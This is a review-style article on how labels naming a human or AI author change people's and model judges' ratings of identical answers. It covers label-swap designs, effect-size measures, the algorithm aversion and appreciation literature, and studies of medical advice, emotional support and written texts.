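# How Labels Naming a Human or AI Author Change the Ratings Given to Answers

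## What a source label is and how its effect is measured

A source label is a statement, shown to a rater, of who or what wrote an answer, such as "Written by a physician" or "AI-generated." A label can be false, so researchers distinguish it from the actual source, the person or system that wrote the text. People often score the same text differently after reading a label, and so do language models that act as raters. This matters because AI developers use such scores to compare and train their systems.

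The simplest experiment on labels uses one answer and three groups of raters. One group reads the answer with no label, another with a label naming a human author, and the third with a label naming an AI. Researchers assign raters to the groups at random, so any reliable difference between the groups' ratings should come from the label. Todasco and Cesare (2026) ran this experiment on very short fiction in *Know Your Author*. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and 300 online participants each read one of them. Some saw the line "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" above the story, some saw "Author: Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", and the rest saw no author line. The wording of each story was the same in all three groups.

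The label effect is the change in a rating or choice that the label alone causes while the text stays the same.

### Ratings, choices and their uses

Raters judge answers in two main formats. In an absolute rating, the rater reads one answer and scores it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives a typical 1–5 scale, on which 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful and 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. In a pairwise choice, the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes noting how much better it is. Some early training projects recorded this preference on an eight-step scale, which has no midpoint, so raters could not choose a tie. The projects then trained only on which answer the rater preferred, not on how strongly.

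Labels probably have different effects on pairwise choices and single-answer ratings. In a pairwise choice, the rater can see "human" and "AI" side by side, while someone rating a single answer sees one label and compares the text with their own standard.

Preference collection means gathering such ratings or choices to rank or train models. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. In its basic form, each model $i$ has a strength $s_i$ and beats model $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$, so a model with strength 3 should win three out of four votes against a model with strength 1. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, and votes cast with the names visible do not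 count towards the ranking.

Developers also use people's choices to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts how much a person would like a given answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Lambert explains that this works largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The reward model can also reproduce raters' habits, such as marking down anything with an AI label.

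Many raters are now model judges, which are language models that score a single answer, choose between two, or rank a whole list. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes this as a job one could have given to a human judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists evaluating models and learning from AI feedback among the uses of judges that choose between two answers. The judge often also writes a rationale, an explanation of its verdict. To test a model judge for label effects, an experimenter types the label into the prompt.

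### Hiding, showing and swapping labels

Raters see no statement about the source in the blind condition and correct labels in the true-label condition. In the swapped-label condition, they see AI text labeled as human and human text labeled as AI.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested all three conditions on paid online raters in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, using models that are now several generations old. Each pair had one human text and one AI text written for the same task, such as two summaries of one news article. For each type of task, raters judged 600 pairs per condition, with three raters per pair, and no one could work in more than one condition of the same task. In the blind condition, the texts were identified only as 1 and 2. Haverals and Martin (2026) ran a similar experiment in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book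 that retells one incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles. Their 556 human raters chose between Queneau's version, in English translation, and GPT-4's attempt at the same style, and 13 model judges did the same task.

Comparing the blind and true-label conditions shows whether labels change raters' choices, and the swapped-label condition helps show why. If human-written summaries win more often when raters see the true labels, the label may be swaying raters by itself, or it may be drawing their attention to real merits they had missed. If the votes follow the labels when the labels are swapped, those merits cannot be the whole explanation, because the summaries have not changed. Swapping labels requires deceiving the raters. Zhu and colleagues defended the deception as brief, harmless and necessary, and Todasco and Cesare, who also used a false label, debriefed their participants at the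 end.

Todasco and Cesare point out that much of the evidence on how people receive AI work comes from comparing different human and AI pieces. If each piece carries its correct label, such a comparison cannot separate the effect of quality from the effect of the label. Let $q$ be the number of points by which the AI text outscores the human text when both carry the same label, and let $b$ be the number of points that a human label adds relative to an AI label. With true labels, the AI text's lead is $q-b$. A lead of zero could mean that the texts are equally good and the label has no effect, or that the AI text is half a point better and the human label adds half a point. A study can separate the two effects by also swapping the labels, which makes the AI text's lead $q+b$. Half the difference between the two leads is $b$, and half their sum is $q$.

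A 2×2 design crosses an answer's actual source with its stated source, which makes four combinations. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 150 health questions, each with one answer from a human professional and one from the model GPT-4o, and put a human or an AI label on either answer. Forty people without medical training rated their trust in a selection of these answers on a five-point scale, and model judges rated the same items. Among the people, the AI answers led by 0.11 points under true labels and by 0.36 under swapped ones, so a human label raised trust by about an eighth of a point and actual AI authorship raised it by just under a quarter. The true-label ratings alone would have shown a small lead for AI and no sign of a label effect.

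That calculation assumes that a human label has the same effect on both kinds of text. Researchers can test this assumption when they have ratings for all four combinations of label and text. If the label's effect differs between the two kinds of text, statisticians call the difference an interaction. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, tested for an interaction using physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions and found none.

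Researchers can measure the effect of a label alone without comparing answers from different sources. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed everyone the same medical advice and told separate groups that it came from a physician, an AI, or both. ChatGPT had drafted the advice and a physician had edited it, so the joint label was the true one.

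### Putting a number on the effect

In an invented example, one answer averages 3.9 on a 1–5 scale in the blind condition, 3.7 with an AI label and 4.0 with a human label. The penalty is the drop from the blind score with the AI label, here 0.2. The premium is the rise from the blind score with the human label, here 0.1. Their sum, 0.3, is the total label effect. Without a blind group, researchers could measure the total but could not tell whether raters mark machines down, mark people up, or both.

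Whether a difference of 0.3 is large depends on how much scores vary among raters who see the same label. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 0.75, then $d = 0.3/0.75 = 0.4$. If scores also follow a bell curve, a random rater from the human-label group would give a higher score than a random rater from the AI-label group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Researchers often call a $d$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these thresholds are arbitrary and that comparison with other effects in the literature is a better guide.

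Comparisons of $d$ across studies should account for how each study calculated the spread. Averages over twenty raters vary much less than single raters do, so the same 0.3 difference in ratings gives a far larger $d$ when researchers calculate the spread from averages. Detecting small effects also takes many raters. Reis and colleagues planned for 350 people per label to have a 95% chance of detecting a $d$ of about 0.27. Todasco and Cesare had 254 usable participants across three groups and acknowledge that they could detect medium effects but not small ones.

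For pairwise choices, the natural measure is a shift in percentage points. Suppose raters pick the AI text in 45% of pairs under true labels and in 60% under swapped labels. The shift is 15 percentage points, but it is also a relative rise of one third, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhu and colleagues report that the score for human texts in one task rose by 32.9% once raters saw correct labels. That score went from 48.8% to 64.8%, a shift of 16 percentage points.

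Many papers give an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the invented example, the odds of choosing the AI text rise from 45/55, or 0.82, to 60/40, or 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.82, or about 1.8. The probability of choosing the AI text rises by a smaller factor, 60/45, or about 1.33. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes a case from malaria testing in which an odds ratio of 2.7 corresponds to a probability only 1.45 times as high. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states that odds ratios always look more dramatic than the matching ratio of probabilities.

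Cohen's $h$ is the counterpart of $d$ for percentages. It equals $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$, so a shift of a given size counts for more near 0% or 100% than around 50%. In the invented example, $h$ is 0.30. Haverals and Martin report a modest shift among their human raters in all three forms, as 13.7 percentage points, an odds ratio of 1.75 and an $h$ of 0.28.

### What can spoil a design

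Some raters don't register the label. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of 300 participants (14.3%) failed to identify the author on the label, although 42 of those 43 had understood the story. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, 9.4% named the wrong source. If a label changes ratings by 0.3 points among raters who notice it and has no effect on the others, a miss rate of 14.3% reduces the measured effect to about 0.26 points.

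Excluding these raters can also bias the result. In simulations for *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026), keeping inattentive respondents biased the estimated effect towards zero, but keeping only those who had passed imperfect attention checks also biased it. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept 1,454 after several checks, one of which was to name the stated author correctly. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If random assignment split the groups evenly, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot group, and the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

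Disbelief is harder to detect than inattention, because a rater can remember a label and still think it is false. Swapped labels are especially likely to be disbelieved, since a text that reads like a chatbot's may be labeled as a human's. Todasco and Cesare's check asked who wrote the story, so a suspicious reader could answer with their own guess. The failure rate reached 27% for one of the AI-written stories under the human label, compared with 12% elsewhere. Some of the readers who failed may have doubted the label rather than overlooked it.

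Raters who see the same text both with and without a label can work out what the researchers are testing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants rated a text, learned that AI had written or edited some percentage of it, rated it again and explained any change. A participant may well change the score because a change seems expected, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tried to provoke this effect in 11 standard tasks and found bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026) concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. But in the invented example, where the standard deviation is 0.75, an effect of 0.13 standard deviations is about 0.1 points, as large as the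 entire premium.

The usual remedy is to keep each rater in one condition, as Haverals and Martin did. Their blind raters saw no mention of AI in the task. Other blind conditions have drawn raters' attention to authorship. Zhu and colleagues asked their blind raters to guess which text was human before choosing the better one. In a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, which *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses, the consent page told everyone that the study was about perceptions of authorship. As a compromise, Sun and colleagues let each person see both labels, but never on the same answer.

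A label can convey prestige as well as a source. Porter and Machery's human label named a known poet, so the poet's fame may explain part of any advantage it gave. Haverals and Martin's labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", compared a celebrated author with a product. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", then with an "award-winning AI" against an unnamed human. The shift stayed about the same size each time. But only models acted as judges in these repeats, so it is unclear how much of the human raters' shift came from Queneau's name.

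Even the blind condition can differ from the others by more than the missing information. Todasco and Cesare removed the whole author line for their unlabelled group instead of writing something such as "Author: Anonymous", so those readers also were not reminded that the story had an author. When Sun and colleagues tested model judges, they controlled for this with a placebo label that had the same format and position as the real ones but a meaningless tag in place of "human" or "AI".

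## When people distrust machine advice and when they prefer it

Psychologists studied how people treat a machine's judgment long before chatbots existed, usually by asking people to choose a forecaster or take advice from one. Two influential papers from that research seem to contradict each other. One describes algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when the machine's is as good or better. The other describes algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when people believe it comes from a machine.

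### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet on forecasts. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers. They used data on real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well each had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the bet, one group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves, a third did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten new applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

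Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. They were also less confident in it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the group that had seen no forecasts and 2.49 in the group that had seen only the model's, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. People who had seen only their own forecasts, which had larger errors, did not become significantly less confident in themselves.

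The pattern held when the researchers switched to ranking US states by airline passengers, where people made almost twice as much error as the model. It also held when people chose between the model and another participant's forecasts, so pride in their own judgment cannot fully explain it. High expectations of the model may be part of the explanation. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 exactly right. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which would make a human's error easier to excuse.

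The forecasts in these experiments really came from the model or the person, and the groups differed in whether they had seen the results, so the experiments did not test the effect of a source label.

### Giving more weight to an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, came closer to a label experiment, because they gave everyone the same advice and varied only the description of its source. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Some read that this was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply took the average. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved towards the advice:

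$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{second guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.45 when the advice came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from other people ($d = 0.42$). Someone who first guessed 150 pounds would end at about 156 with the algorithm label and 154 with the human one. The researchers found similar gaps when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). They also asked 119 academics to predict the dating result, and on average the academics expected people to favor the human advice.

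The label probably works as a hint about quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets, found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. By that measure, people in the photograph experiment treated "other participants" roughly as a poor adviser and "an algorithm" nearly as a good one.

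The effect does not appear in every group or experiment. Logg and colleagues gave the photograph task and several forecasts to 70 US national security professionals, who put little weight on advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, they were less accurate than ordinary online participants. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) replotted data another team published in 2022 and found that people changed their beliefs in much the same way whether the advice was labeled human or AI.

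### Why the two findings are compatible

In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to the human or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over their own judgment. As Logg and colleagues complain, other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, when its main finding is that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err.

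Whether people prefer machine advice also depends on who gives the human advice. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, it mostly came from ordinary participants with no special knowledge. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to judge how much of a news article a person had written, with advice from ChatGPT, fellow students or linguistic experts. The students relied more on both ChatGPT and the experts than on their peers.

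*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes the Capability–Personalization Framework to explain the wider literature. According to the framework, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and see no need for attention to someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer the human. Jackson Lu, a co-author, gives the same explanation in MIT's *How we really judge AI*.

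Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task needed personalization. People preferred AI where it seemed capable and the task did not need personalization, with an average effect of $d = 0.27$. Elsewhere they preferred humans ($d = -0.50$). According to MIT Sloan, people welcomed AI for uses such as predicting a product's sales and dating a painting to an art period.

The framework fits both older papers fairly well. Forecasting airline traffic is impersonal, so the choice should depend on capability. People start out thinking that an algorithm will beat another participant, and they become less confident of this when they see it make mistakes. But this loss of confidence does not explain everything Dietvorst and colleagues found. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on it if they had not seen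 it perform and only 55% if they had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human.

Evidence on medical care only partly fits the framework. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed a 2019 paper that concluded people always prefer a human provider. They found this was true only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When people knew the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred it. This supports the condition about capability, but most people would call medical care personal, and for personal tasks the framework predicts aversion however good the AI is.

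The evidence for appreciation is also less secure than it looks from the average. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would fall four times out of five. For tasks that met both conditions, this interval ran from $-0.14$ to $0.67$ with eight outliers removed, so a new study could well find a mild preference for humans. The coders' ratings also reflect outsiders' views of AI, which may differ from those of the participants in each study.

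### How large the resistance is on average

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average of $d = -0.21$, a small preference for humans. The detailed results, published online as *Descriptive Statistics*, give a 95% prediction interval of $-1.20$ to $0.78$, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular study's result.

The way researchers set up the comparison accounts for some of this spread.

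| Feature of the study | Average $d$ |
|---|---|
| The human alternative is an expert | −0.27 |
| The human alternative is not an expert | 0.01 |
| Each participant judges both human and AI | −0.38 |
| Each participant judges only one of them | −0.19 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 |
| Outcome is a feeling | −0.31 |
| Outcome is a behavior | −0.22 |
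| Outcome is a belief or judgment | −0.11 |

About 81% of the effect sizes compared AI with a human expert, so the average of $-0.21$ mostly reflects resistance to AI as a replacement for experts. When AI was compared with non-experts, people showed no preference on average, which is closer to what Logg and colleagues found than the overall average is.

Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance is often an artifact of how researchers study it. The figures for the human alternative and for whether people judged one source or both support this argument. Other study features made little difference. The average was $-0.16$ in studies with real incentives and $-0.22$ in the others. It was also slightly more negative in field settings than elsewhere, but neither difference was statistically significant.

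The two meta-analyses agree that AI fares better when each participant judges only one source, but they disagree about outcome types and robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behavior, while Zehnle and colleagues found that feelings were the most negative, followed by behavior and then beliefs. *AI aversion or appreciation?* also found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest resistance to robots, at $-0.83$, although only 13 of their effect sizes involved robots.

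### Whether resistance is shrinking

In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average effect was $-0.42$ for studies from 2015 to 2019 and $-0.12$ for later ones. For beliefs and judgments it went from $-0.31$ to $0.02$, which is no detectable resistance. Feelings changed more, from $-0.60$ to $-0.17$, but people still liked AI less. The studies in this meta-analysis end in 2023, and those in *AI aversion or appreciation?* end in 2022, so neither provides much evidence about people who use chatbots every day. Part of the trend may come from changes in the topics and comparisons that researchers chose.

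In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers, so the labels alone don't explain these ratings. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief is unlikely to explain the result.

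General attitudes toward AI have moved the other way in surveys. In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew figures collected in *Invisible AI*, a company blog post by Dejan. These surveys do not contradict the experiments, because a person can worry about AI's place in society and still think its answer to a tax question is correct. The surveys may better predict how people will react to an AI label on a poem or a piece of music.

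*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which people preferred a system described as an "algorithm" to one described as a "chatbot". The advantage Logg and colleagues found for "an algorithm" may therefore not extend to a label such as "Written by ChatGPT".

### From choosing an adviser to rating an answer

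People who rate answers for preference collection have a different task from most participants in this literature. In *Algorithm Aversion* and *Algorithm appreciation*, people saw a number without any reasoning, so the source was one of the few clues to its quality. A preference rater usually sees a whole answer and can check its claims, follow its argument and notice its tone, so the label should matter less, at least when the rater knows enough to judge the content. Only 13 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effect sizes come from studies that gave people an explanation from the AI. In the list of articles behind *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, only a few concern reading a text, and those are mostly about automated news.

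Raters also don't face the consequences of following the advice. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. People who had to decide generally preferred human advice, while bystanders' evaluations of human and AI content did not differ significantly. This is the most direct evidence on whether findings about advisers carry over to ratings, and it suggests that much of the resistance to AI advice does not. Labels may still affect ratings, because an average difference near zero can combine penalties for some kinds of text with advantages for others.

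People's choices can also change with the task when every adviser is an AI. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from several AI advisers, then chose among them for new tasks. Their choices shifted towards advisers whose recommendations matched their own values. They were also more likely to refuse all AI help when the AI would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task. A high rating for an answer is therefore weak evidence that the rater would let its author act for them.

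The two meta-analyses agree on the effect of study design, so raters should resist AI answers more when they see labeled human and AI answers side by side than when they rate a single answer. Zehnle and colleagues found about twice as much resistance when participants judged both sources. Applying this to labeled answers remains a prediction, because judging two advisers in one study differs from choosing between two texts on one screen, and because Logg and colleagues found a preference for the algorithm even in a direct choice. In one of their experiments, 75% of participants who could pick their adviser chose the algorithm over another person.

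### A factual answer, personal advice and a poem

A factual answer, such as the melting point of copper, doesn't need to be tailored to the person asking. The framework therefore predicts that the effect of an AI label depends on the human named in the alternative label. If that human is "another user", most people will probably think the AI more capable, and the AI label should raise ratings. If it is "a professor of metallurgy", they may not, and the AI label should lower ratings. On a 1–5 scale with a standard deviation of 0.75, the framework's average effects would be a gain of about 0.2 points in the first case and a loss of nearly 0.4 in the second. Both figures are probably too large for an answer that the rater can easily look up.

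Advice on whether to leave a job or how to invest one's savings depends on personal circumstances, so the framework predicts aversion even if people think the AI is very capable. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) comes close to testing this. In the experiment, 285 US adults read advice on eight personal-finance decisions and rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten outcomes, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The direction fits the framework, but *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, explains that the researchers varied the style of the advice separately from the label while keeping the underlying recommendation consistent. People still liked the expert style best when they saw no label, so some of the experts' lead came from the writing. The comparison with experts also cannot show whether people objected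 to impersonal advice or thought the experts were more competent.

Paid raters usually judge advice meant for someone else, so they should care less about personal treatment. The framework would therefore predict a smaller penalty for an AI label when a rater scores an answer about a stranger's divorce than when the person getting divorced reads it. The bystander results are consistent with this.

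A poem written for the general reader doesn't need to fit anyone's circumstances, so the framework predicts aversion unless people think AI writes better poems than humans do. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the average effect without the outliers was $-0.47$ for tasks where AI seemed less capable and personalization unnecessary. Emotional content alone does not seem to make people averse to AI. When the researchers re-sorted the tasks by how emotional they were, people showed no significant preference either way on emotional tasks for which AI seemed capable.

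The framework also implies that the penalty on poems will turn into a preference for AI once readers believe that AI is the better poet. This is doubtful, because some readers may value a poem as the expression of a human life, which better writing from a machine would not give them. The closest evidence is a meta-analysis of studies on pictures, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, which found small penalties for AI in people's sensory and emotional responses and a moderate one in responses about knowledge and meaning. This is roughly what we would expect if people object more to the absence of a human author than to poor workmanship. The penalty also varied with age, which the paper takes as a sign of a generational shift.

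## How people rate the same answer under a human or AI label

Experiments that changed only the label on medical advice, emotional support, essays and fiction give more direct evidence about rated answers than the research on advisers. Most found that a human label raises ratings somewhat. Several also compared text by people with text by AI, and the AI text's advantage in ratings was often larger than the drop caused by an AI label.

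### Medical advice

In the 2024 experiments by Reis and colleagues, participants read four short exchanges in which a layperson asked about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and received a single reply. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted the replies. Participants rated how reliable, empathetic and easy to understand the replies were.

The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. Participants told that a physician wrote the advice rated it higher on empathy ($d = 0.27$) and reliability ($d = 0.28$) than those told that an AI wrote it. Ratings of how easy the advice was to understand did not differ.

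The second experiment, with 1,230 people matched to the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, showed the same pattern. Participants also said how willing they would be to follow the advice, and the AI label lowered their willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations. They could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice, and 18.5% did so under the AI label, compared with 19.3% under the physician label. Saving a link requires no commitment, so this is weak evidence about whose advice people would follow, but it suggests that a lower rating need not mean less interest in the tool.

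Reis and colleagues used the same replies throughout, so they could not compare the effect of the label with the effect of the actual source. Ruben and colleagues compared the two using 65 questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply on five-point scales. The table gives both effects in points, with the label effect averaged over the two kinds of text and the source effect averaged over the two labels.

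| What participants rated | Gain from a physician label | Gain from ChatGPT's authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Empathy | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Wanting a doctor to respond this way | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| How good the reply was overall | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Quality of information | 0.19 | 0.91 |

Empathy ratings were highest for ChatGPT's replies that participants thought a physician had written (3.65) and lowest for physicians' replies that they thought a chatbot had written (2.33). With true labels, ChatGPT's replies were still rated higher than the physicians' (3.30 versus 2.58).

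To find out why, the researchers had eleven assistants code the replies without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's replies contained more reassurance, more acknowledgment of the patient's feelings and more encouragement to follow up. The physicians' replies seemed more rushed, scoring 2.42 on a three-point scale compared with 1.11 for ChatGPT's. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, so doctors with more time might have closed some of the gap.

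The estimate of the source effect is more secure than the estimate of the label effect, because the attention checks left unequal numbers of participants under the two labels but almost equal numbers reading each kind of text (721 for ChatGPT's replies and 733 for the physicians'). The checks therefore probably had little effect on the comparison between authors, even if they biased the comparison between labels.

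Other studies have found similar differences between ratings of human and AI answers when raters did not know who wrote them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, describes one in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions. They gave ChatGPT-4's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70.

### Emotional support

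People may care more about who is replying when the reply is about their own troubles than when they judge a reply to someone else. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. Some read that a person had replied and others that an AI had. Those who saw the human label found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings. The difference persisted when the researchers varied the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the language model that wrote them.

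Some participants suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped with a reply labeled as human, and they rated that reply as less empathetic and supportive. A human label therefore has its full effect only when raters believe it, and raters' own guesses about authorship can have some of the same effect as a label.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both the label and the actual source. Participants described a difficult situation, received a reply from a person or from Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot, and rated how heard it made them feel. Bing Chat's replies made participants feel more heard than the human ones did, but participants felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. A separate group of raters judged the AI better at offering emotional support without adding too many practical suggestions.

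The two effects were about the same size. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) notes that people felt equally heard by the AI and the human when both were correctly labeled, so neither effect would have been visible from ratings under correct labels alone.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that people rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew which were which. Participants judged, as third parties, pairs of replies to short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4. In one experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers. The AI's replies scored 0.65 points higher on a five-point compassion scale when raters did not know the sources and 0.27 points higher when they did. In another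 experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at crisis lines in Toronto, and the AI's lead fell from 0.83 points to 0.38 when raters knew the sources.

Choices between the two replies moved in the same direction. Blind raters picked the AI's reply 68% of the time against the selected writers and 74% of the time against the crisis volunteers. Raters who saw the sources picked it 57% and 62% of the time, respectively. Nobody saw swapped labels, so bias may not account for all of these drops of 11 and 12 percentage points.

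*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found much weaker label effects. The study used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant rated five of them, either all labelled human, all labelled AI or all unlabelled. The AI's advice was rated 4.02 for quality and the human advice 3.58 ($d = 0.41$). The label had no significant effect on ratings of quality or of any of three kinds of empathy.

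This result is less of a contradiction than it looks, because Festor and colleagues treated an effect as significant only if $p$ was below 0.01, and the label's effect on quality had $p = 0.038$. In their table of averages, the AI label has the lowest score on all four measures, for both human-written and AI-written advice. On quality, advice labeled as AI scored 0.12 points lower than advice labeled as human when a human wrote it, and 0.22 points lower when an AI wrote it. With a standard deviation of about 1.1, the average gap is roughly $d = 0.15$, which is small but not zero.

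The AI's advice scored 4.13 for quality with the human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with the AI label. Most of the gap between the two labels is therefore a penalty for AI rather than a premium for humans, because the advice scored almost as high with no label as with the human label.

Two features of Festor and colleagues' study design may explain why they found less of a label effect than Ovsyannikova and colleagues did. Each participant saw only one label, "human" or "AI", so nobody could compare the two. The researchers also chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, which may have made the AI label harder to believe. They dropped 288 of 931 participants for misremembering what they had been told about the source.

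Ratings also don't capture everything people want from emotional support. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants scored the AI's replies higher but still preferred to get replies from a person. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. People might therefore prefer not to use a system even if it ranked well on rated empathy.

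### Summaries, essays and stories

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues asked paid raters to choose between a human text and an AI text in three tasks. The table shows the share who chose the text that a person had actually written.

| Task | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting for readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarizing news | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

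Without labels, raters slightly preferred the AI's texts in every task. With true labels, clear majorities chose the human texts. With swapped labels, even larger majorities chose the AI's texts, which were now labeled as human. When raters without labels were asked which text a person had written, they did little better than chance. They were wrong about half the time for rewriting and arguments and 43% of the time for summaries.

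True labels reversed the preference for AI texts in Zhu and colleagues' tasks, while in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments the AI stayed ahead. The labels had fairly similar effects in both, lowering the AI's share of choices by 15 or 16 percentage points in Zhu and colleagues' tasks and by 11 or 12 in the choices between compassionate replies. But without labels, people chose the AI's compassionate replies 68% or 74% of the time and its summaries, rewrites and arguments only 51% to 55% of the time, so even a 15-point drop would have left the replies ahead.

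Time pressure may have added to the effect, since a rater in a hurry has good reason to rely on the label. In the summary task, raters had to read a news article and two summaries, and the median time was about four minutes.

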